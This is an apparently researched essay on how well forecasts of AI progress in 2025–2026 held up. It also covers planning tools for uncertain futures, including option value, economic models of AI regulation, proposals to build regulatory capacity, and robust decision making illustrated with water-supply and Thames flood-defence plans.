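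In principle, a planner could therefore forecast some jumps by measuring the steps separately and calculating when models will be able to complete the whole task. The jumps still matter, because an incomplete cyberattack does no damage and defenders are affected by the sudden change in whether models can finish one. The calculation requires knowing what the steps are, and it will be wrong if models learn to notice and repair their own mistakes, which makes long tasks much easier than pⁿ implies.

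Attempts to predict abilities from scale have had mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report said the company had successfully predicted the model's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The report also described a reasoning test on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task to predict the scale at which the ability would appear without that training. The method worked for models using up to four times as much computing power. Developers were increasing their computing power about fourfold each year, so the method might give a year's warning. When OpenAI's loss data came out in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz,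 that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Test scores

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to AI work and inclined to expect rapid progress.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
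|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with known answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
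| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good on the whole. Their accuracy on FrontierMath is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent around the time of the survey, and the survey's organisers updated the reference figures. The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny, so part of their error came from misjudging corporate behaviour.

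Forecasts made over a longer period did much worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including the author's own, against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, more than three years early. Todd also forecast 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. The best score had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

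In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun the year before would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new, and Todd attributes many of these errors to that choice. METR's time horizons show how large such errors can be. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update that put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. From a starting point of one hour, the slower trend gives tasks of about 11 hours after two years, and the faster one gives about 116 hours. According to Todd, most forecasters expected the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it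 in April.

Different measures can also share a fault. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. The 2024 acceleration appeared in both time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index, but the post suggests a common measurement problem could have produced it in both.

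Forecasting from new tests is especially hard. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like puzzles, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified a score of 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The March scores were almost no help in predicting how soon this would happen, because a model can score near zero whether it is close to solving long puzzles or far from it. A very low score is therefore weak evidence that planners have plenty of time.

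### Mathematical discovery

In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

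These were part of a much wider change. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

Todd had followed AI closely and been more optimistic than most, but gave only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027. Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. This was reasonable to believe in 2025, and it shows that a planner who is right about a test can still misjudge the ability it is supposed to represent.

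Knowing the scale of the change also doesn't help much in forecasting which individual problems will be solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 release for which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems. The model produced results on 372, of which 63 per cent were full solutions and 27 per cent solved special cases. After a release like this, a forecaster might estimate what share of similar problems the next model will solve. This would be enough to decide how many referees to hire, but someone whose encryption depended on one particular problem staying unsolved would need a plan that doesn't rely on the estimate.

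### Incidents and dangerous abilities

The 2025 survey asked respondents to forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65 per cent for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 per cent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three happened. Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. These three answers score about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the result gives planners no reason for confidence. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed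 that category during the year.

Those levels describe what a model could help someone do. Forecasting actual incidents is harder, because serious ones are rare and their absence is weak evidence that the rate is low. If a type of incident occurs at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5 per cent when rt is about 3. Three years without an incident are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent standard, with a rate of one a year. The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is probably unrealistic when the models and the number of users change every few months. Frequent minor incidents are easier to forecast, because a planner can count them and follow the trend.

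### Political reactions

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI developers endorsed slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times in US Eastern Time. At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. An hour later Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct.

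Several of the pressures behind this were visible beforehand. Data centres were unpopular, congressional elections were less than two months away, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning. An observer could have forecast that AI would become a bigger political issue that autumn, but would have found it much harder to forecast that four competitors would agree in a day. The sequence looks a little like Granovetter's crowd, in which each person who joins makes it easier for the next to join. However, Altman had told an interviewer the day before that safety work was one reason OpenAI would not go public that year, so he may not have needed much persuading.

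Earlier forecasts of public opinion might have misled a planner. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. Anyone who concluded that AI would remain a minor political issue would have been badly prepared nine months later. In September, a planner could also have made the opposite mistake of expecting a slowdown because people had endorsed one, though endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying it out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

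### Could a planner have known whom to believe?

Some forecasters were close, which counts against calling the progress of 2025 and 2026 unforecastable. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for what they expected in six would have worked pretty well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers thought extreme, was also among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described, but its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

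But a forecast that proves right is useful only if people had grounds to trust it at the time. In early 2025 a sensible government might have relied on superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and discounted executives who were using their predictions to raise money. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd's rule for adjusting executives' predictions fits the past 18 months well, but Todd devised it after seeing what happened in those months.

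A correct forecast can also be luck. If 100 people each predict a different year in the same century, one of them has to be right, and that isn't evidence of skill. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast pure fantasy. One correct prediction can't show whether Schmidt had better reasons than Marcus.

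Stronger evidence would come from people who forecast well repeatedly, and the 2025 survey offers a little such evidence. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th of the 421, and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and co-wrote METR's analysis of loss, came third. But people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a planner could not have picked the better forecasters by asking when they expected human-level AI.

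Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have no track record to check. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, a US research organisation, reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report found that forecasts from all these methods had moved earlier but that none had been tested against an outcome. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. In the same survey, the forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116. Changing only the wording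 of a question could move the answers by ten to 15 years.

Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations from the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Averaging their answers would hide this deep uncertainty. The researchers recommend using AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy, because officials can't learn from a probability alone whether their actions would change it.

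Although most forecasts of AI ability were too slow, planners would do better to set a different margin for each quantity than to move every date earlier. Moving every date earlier would have improved the forecasts of mathematics and revenue but worsened those of SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. It would also be better to review forecasts more often when a trend breaks. Todd's forecasts improved by the end of 2025, once a year of data had shown which trend was continuing.

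| Quantity | Record | What a plan may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a planned training run | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's from far smaller runs | The developer can forecast it well if the method stays the same |
| Loss of the best model on a given date | OpenAI's fell about seven times faster from February 2026 | The trend may break without public warning |
| Scores on established tests, one year ahead | Median forecasts for 2025 mostly close; Cybench 20 points too low | A usable central estimate, with room for faster progress |
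| Scores on such tests beyond a year | FrontierMath reached 94% more than three years before Todd expected | Either the old or the new trend could hold, so review often |
| Scores on a new test | ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 70% in eight months | A score near zero gives no assurance of time |
| A particular new ability | Researchers' median for a famous mathematics problem was 28 years late | No reliable date; measuring the separate steps may give some warning |
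| AI companies' revenue | The 2025 forecast was about half the outcome | Growth may be much faster than forecast |
| Serious incidents | Too few scored forecasts to judge | A quiet period is weak evidence of safety |
| Political reactions | Public concern overestimated in 2025; four rival leaders endorsed pacing in one day in 2026 | Support for new rules may appear or disappear within days |
| Arrival of AGI | No forecast yet tested against an outcome | Several dates, including early ones, each with its own preparations |

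## Deciding what to do now and what to postpone

Planners without a reliable forecast still have to make decisions, but they can usually postpone some of them. A government can hire specialists this year and decide next year whether to license AI models. A company can finish training a model and delay its release. Waiting delays the benefits and may let competitors move first, but planners may know more when they decide. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first in decisions about wilderness and factories and only recently in decisions about AI.

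### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. If the owners leave it alone this year, they can still build next year, but once they have built, they can't get the wilderness back. Owners who expect to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to build now than owners who look only at today's average estimate. This is true even of owners who don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

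Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open when people will learn more before they have to make it. The version that comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry is called quasi-option value, and it counts only the learning:

quasi-option value = value of waiting and learning − value of waiting and learning nothing.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to gather new information.

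Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made similar reasoning popular among business economists with *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory usually can't recover the money, so by building now it gives up the chance to wait and see. Dixit and Pindyck concluded that the expected return has to exceed the cost by at least the value of that chance. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that their option value is the net gain from postponing, whereas quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who has already decided to postpone.

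An invented example shows both. Suppose a company has an AI model that it can't take back once it has published it. Publishing is worth 10 if the model is safe and −40 if it is harmful, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5,

so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the release. If the company waits a year, a safe release will be worth only 8. But if a year of testing is certain to reveal any harm, the company will publish only a safe model, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. It should wait, even though releasing now has a positive expected value.

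Real tests miss things. If they reveal harm with chance d, waiting is worth

7.2 − 4(1 − d),

which exceeds 5 only when d is greater than 0.45. If the company learns nothing (d = 0), waiting is worth 3.2, which is 1.8 worse than releasing now. The quasi-option value is 4d, so waiting pays when 4d is more than the 1.8 that the delay costs. With perfect tests the quasi-option value is 4, and the net gain from postponing, in Dixit and Pindyck's sense, is 2.2.

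Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the company learns enough, and false alarms reduce its value. If the tests catch 80 per cent of harmful models but wrongly condemn 20 per cent of safe ones, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 4.96, slightly less than releasing now. Before postponing anything, a planner should probably write down which tests somebody will run in the meantime and how likely those tests are to find the harm, because the company will often know more next year but may not know enough to justify waiting.

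A small trial can be better than either committing now or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of companies adopting AI, points out that a company that only waits keeps its flexibility but builds no ability of its own, while a pilot has a limited cost and teaches the company something. It also cites a warning from earlier research that not every decision taken in stages is a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses, and a real choice still to make. For example, releasing a model to a thousand users is not a real pilot if the company hasn't decided what would make it stop.

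### Harms can be permanent, and so can rules

Waiting looked like the flexible choice in the example because only the release was irreversible, but in practice the policy may be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad showed in 1996 that climate policy has this problem. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain, but a society can't recover what it spends on equipment to cut them, which is a reason to hold back until it knows more. The OECD notes more generally that a policy's costs may be as hard to recover as the losses it prevents.

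David Collingridge described the same difficulty for new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change it cheaply but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma of control. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because better forecasting was unlikely to solve the problem.

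Collingridge's advice applies to laws as well. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that systems of regulation are harder to change than people expect. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the United States passed to get ahead of home taping and which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. That estimate depends on how much nuclear power people would otherwise have built, but changing the rules later cannot reverse any deaths they caused. An expiry date makes a rule easier to undo, but the rule may then lapse before anyone needs it, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did.

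A company or country that waits may also lose its lead, which weakens the case for waiting and is left out of the simple example. Suppose the tests are perfect, but there is a chance r that a rival will publish an equally harmful model during the year. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 4r, which beats releasing now only if r is below 0.55. A developer that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless gains little by waiting, although it would gain a lot if they all waited.

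### What economic models of AI regulation conclude

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether to slow AI down, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that it is harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model in which society should adopt a new technology gradually. Each sector of the economy can switch to the technology, which grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. People learn about the danger simply as time passes without a disaster. In the model, adoption should start where the possible damage is smallest and speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private companies would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

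Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it appears, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector gets stuck. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The more capable technology takes longer to adopt because they assume that it does more damage when people misuse it, and that fast growth far into the future makes a few years' delay matter less. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

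These decades depend heavily on how slowly the evidence arrives. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, four years without a disaster reduce the chance of one only from 20 to about 17 per cent. If a disaster would typically take two years to appear instead of 20, the same four years would reduce the chance to about 3 per cent. They stress that the right numbers are hugely uncertain, and they left out the possibility that using a technology teaches people about its dangers.

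*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) models two periods, in which people can discover harm in the first only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Using it for a one-period trial loses 0.5 on average. But the trial shows whether AI is harmful, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it isn't, in which case society gains 1 in the next period. Counting that later benefit at 0.9 of its value, the trial is worth 1 − 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.13. This is only slightly positive, and it depends on society being able to stop using AI if it proves harmful.

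Gans compared four cases with what society would do if it expected to learn nothing:

| How people learn of harm | If society can stop using AI | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Slow down if adoption looked worthwhile anyway; if not, it may pay to adopt a little in order to learn |
| In the laboratory, or with time | No change | Slow down if adoption looked worthwhile anyway; if not, no change |

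The earlier example shows why being able to stop matters. If the company could recall its model and cut the loss from 40 to 18, releasing immediately would be worth 7.2, as much as a year of perfect testing.

Different harms of AI belong in different cells of this table, so a planner shouldn't apply one answer to all of them. Gans argues that schools can't learn in a laboratory how AI affects students over several years, because students and teachers change their behaviour in response. Schools can mostly undo a bad policy, so it makes sense for some of them to try AI and measure the results. Biological weapons are nearly the opposite case. Specialists can test for much of a model's ability to help make one before the model is released, and nobody can recall a pathogen, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

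A regulator may not know which case it is in. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo pointed out in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that nobody can be sure in advance what an industry will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn at all. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), they allow for learning both by use and by waiting, and prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Fixed waiting periods and caps on computing power are similar but blunter policies. A developer may still go slower than the cap to keep the option of stopping. The proof assumes that developers gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure, so whenever they have reason to hold back, society has at least as much reason. It leaves open where the limit should be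 and who would enforce it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also argue that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. What people learned is a good reason for that view, but the lack of harm is only slight evidence against having waited. In the worked example, releasing now turns out fine nine times out of ten, even when good tests would have made waiting the better decision.

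More time might also help reduce a danger, not just measure it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They cover the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI. A rival could catch up in about a year, so the developer can delay by at most 12 months.

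In this model, danger builds up while a dangerous AI system is running and whenever the developer moves to a stronger one. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so by itself it adds danger from running the systems and removes none from the moves between them. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to a small fixed share of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, spending a year on it alone, then developing at the original pace while still giving all spare computing power to safety, cuts the chance to 2 per cent, but customers would get nothing for 30 months.

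Gan also asks when a regulator could guarantee that the monthly risk stays below a ceiling without using more than the year of delay. This would require enough safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. If that research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits. Nobody has measured how productive it is. The 75 per cent is also a judgement, and Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. Some results depend on other assumptions too. For example, an early pause lowers the risk a little even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. It would not lower the risk if rushing were itself dangerous enough.

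### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments postpone most restrictions on AI but start building the ability to impose good ones immediately. They call this radical optionality and base it on four assumptions:

- AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
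- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the AI exists.

Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" because they think governments should be willing to use almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify a measure, even if there were a 95 per cent chance of it being wasted. This is persuasive about money but less so about skilled people and legislators' time, which are scarce however much a government spends. The same reasoning could also justify nearly any precaution, including strict ones. Winter and Bullock avoid this by treating lost innovation as the one downside that still matters.

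Many of their measures would give governments better information. Developers would report safety tests and security measures to a government office, publish the less sensitive material, and eventually submit to independent audits. By their estimate, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The measures would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. To build skill, governments would pay AI specialists more, keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies, and fund their own testing of models. Governments would also help companies guard models against theft, because a government can't control how people use a model once a foreign power has stolen it.

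Winter and Bullock want legislators to avoid writing details into law that will soon be out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending under $6 million on its base model's final training run. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature. Winter and Bullock also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill in 2025. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably wouldn't have repealed the ban or replaced it with a federal law.

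Libertarians object that governments use the powers they have. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, compares this to giving regulators a hammer and trusting them not to imagine nails. He admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. The essay's answer is that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that hiring people and testing models give officials little to abuse. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers. They point to the US Department of War, which in their view was misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Bullock adds that companies may be glad of a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. That seems right, but supervision by elected politicians offers little protection if those politicians are misusing the powers themselves.

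People who favour precaution object that this approach does too little, since a government that waits for clear evidence of a catastrophic risk may get it too late. Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules in democracies would leave authoritarian states to continue the research, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war as well as cause one. They also rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, but if the coming change is as large and uncertain as they assume, the record of ordinary inventions is weak evidence about it. Their most convincing reply is that a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even somebody who wants one should support better information and staff in the meantime.

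A government has an option only if it can act on it. An agency might employ excellent staff, read every report and correctly identify a dangerous model, but have no legal power to stop its release. It would then have to ask Congress for a law, which might take a long time given Winter and Bullock's count of 27 laws in a year. As a partial answer, they suggest writing triggers into the rules now. This part of the plan probably deserves more weight than they give it, because hiring and reporting can't make up for missing authority when there are only weeks to respond.

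### The option to buy time

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for an option of this kind in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

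The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thought a slowdown in 2026 would be a mistake could still sign without contradiction, which may help explain why so many senior people did. The signatories said companies can't create the option to slow down themselves because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the worked example, this pressure corresponds to a high r, and a way to verify that rivals had also slowed down would reduce r.

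Some signatories added personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. In Gan's model, for example, a slowdown uses up a developer's lead over a rival, and if safety research makes little progress meanwhile, the developer may end up with no lead and a model that is still dangerous.

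## Testing a plan against many futures and building the capacity to respond

A government with the power to slow AI development would still have to decide when to use that power and judge whether the rest of its plan would work. It can study both questions without agreeing on a forecast by searching for futures in which a draft plan fails. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known method for this, robust decision making, and have used it mostly on problems such as water supply, energy and floods. A robust plan does acceptably in many different futures, though it may not be the best plan for any of them.

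### Finding where a plan fails

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends starting with a draft plan and looking for the futures in which it fails. Analysts usually work in the opposite order, making a best estimate of the future and then recommending the plan that suits it. In the recommended method, officials first write down their goals, their draft plan and the assumptions behind it. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and look for what the plan's failures have in common. The officials add measures to prevent those failures, and the analysts test the plan again.

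In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan that relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. In nearly 120 of them, the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate, which counted as failure.

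The failures mostly had three conditions in common. Rain and snow decreased by at least 10 per cent, at least 3 per cent less of that water reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan was at serious risk only when all three happened together. RAND then tested a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in about 30 futures. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years reduced that to 25, and the agency chose this combination. A longer list of measures would have prevented almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

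Failing in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of failure, because nobody knew how likely each future was. The reduction from 120 failures to 30 depends on managers noticing the gap every time and finding the money to close it.

A test like this can also show which disagreements matter. In 2007 Congress debated, and eventually renewed, a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the cost to taxpayers depended mostly on two: how likely a very large attack was, and how much of the uninsured losses Congress would pay. If Congress paid almost any share of those losses, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

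AI policy has no model as well tested as the ones water engineers use. A planner would have to build a cruder one, and might think a plan is strong only because the model leaves out something that would make it fail.

### Choosing by regret

A planner can do a small version of this test on paper. Suppose a government can make no preparation, build standing capacity, or impose strict limits on AI development now, and that AI progress may turn out slow, steady or sudden. The table gives an invented loss for each combination, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the extra loss from not having chosen the best plan for the future that actually came:

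regret = loss from this plan − smallest loss from any plan in the same future.

| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Sudden progress | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (90) | 100 | 90 |
| Standing capacity | 5 (5) | 8 (0) | 30 (20) | 30 | 20 |
| Strict limits now | 25 (25) | 15 (7) | 10 (0) | 25 | 25 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This rule selects standing capacity, whose largest regret is 20. But if its loss under sudden progress were above 35, instead of 30, its regret there would exceed 25 and the rule would favor strict limits. The choice therefore depends on how much trained staff and legal powers would achieve in a sudden transition, which is probably the hardest number in the table to estimate.

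Other reasonable rules lead to different choices. Someone who wants the smallest worst-case loss would choose strict limits, because 25 is less than 30. Someone willing to use probabilities might compare average losses. If slow and steady progress are equally likely, strict limits have the lowest average loss once the chance of sudden progress exceeds about 40 per cent.

How Savage's rule ranks two plans can also depend on which other plans are in the table. If the government deletes "no preparation", the smallest loss under slow progress rises from 0 to 5, and the other two plans tie with a largest regret of 20. Officials could therefore influence the result by listing a plan that nobody intends to adopt. It seems safer to use the table as Lempert and colleagues suggest, to find out what somebody would have to believe to prefer each plan.

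Often the most useful next step is to add a better plan. The government could build standing capacity and also draft strict limits that take effect only if progress suddenly accelerates. If this plan's losses were 6, 9 and 18, its largest regret would be 8, much lower than for any of the original plans. But the loss of 18 assumes the limits take effect in time.

### Changing course in time

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan such changes of course. The planner first identifies the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals, called its adaptation tipping point. The date when a measure reaches that point is its "sell-by date", which is earlier in some futures than in others. The planner then draws a map, like a metro map, on which each measure is a line and the tipping points are stations where the plan has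 to change to another line.

In one of their invented examples, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action A would work for the rest of the century in every scenario, whereas action B would last only about five years before the planner had to switch again. Action C would last the century unless one scenario occurred. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route. A government might sensibly choose C if it was cheap and switching later was easy.

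The switch has to begin before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to prepare:

latest date to decide = date when the current measure stops working − lead time.

If a sea wall will probably be too low in 50 years but could be too low in 40, and a replacement takes 20 years to build, the government will probably have to decide on a replacement in 30 years but should be ready to decide in 20.

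London has the best-known plan of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close to keep storm surges out of the city, opened in the 1980s and was designed to give full protection until 2030. Between 2002 and 2009 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, planned how to protect London for the rest of the century. The investments might cost up to £9 billion, and nobody could predict how far the sea would rise.

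Reeder, who worked for the agency, and Ranger describe in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* how it developed the plan, called Thames Estuary 2100. The planners first asked how much extra water the defences could take. They worked out the water levels at which the river walls would be too low, the Barrier would no longer protect against a one-in-1,000-year surge, and even an improved Barrier would fail. At about five metres of sea-level rise, it would be difficult to protect London in its present form.

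They then designed packages of measures for rises in extreme water levels of up to 4.2 metres by 2100, a deliberately pessimistic figure. Improving the existing Barrier would be enough for a rise of about 2.3 metres, but the worst case would need a new barrage across the river. Later modelling lowered the worst case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres. This did not change what the agency needed to do first, because maintaining and raising the existing defences made sense in all these futures. The agency could leave the choice between improving the Barrier and building a new one until about 2050.

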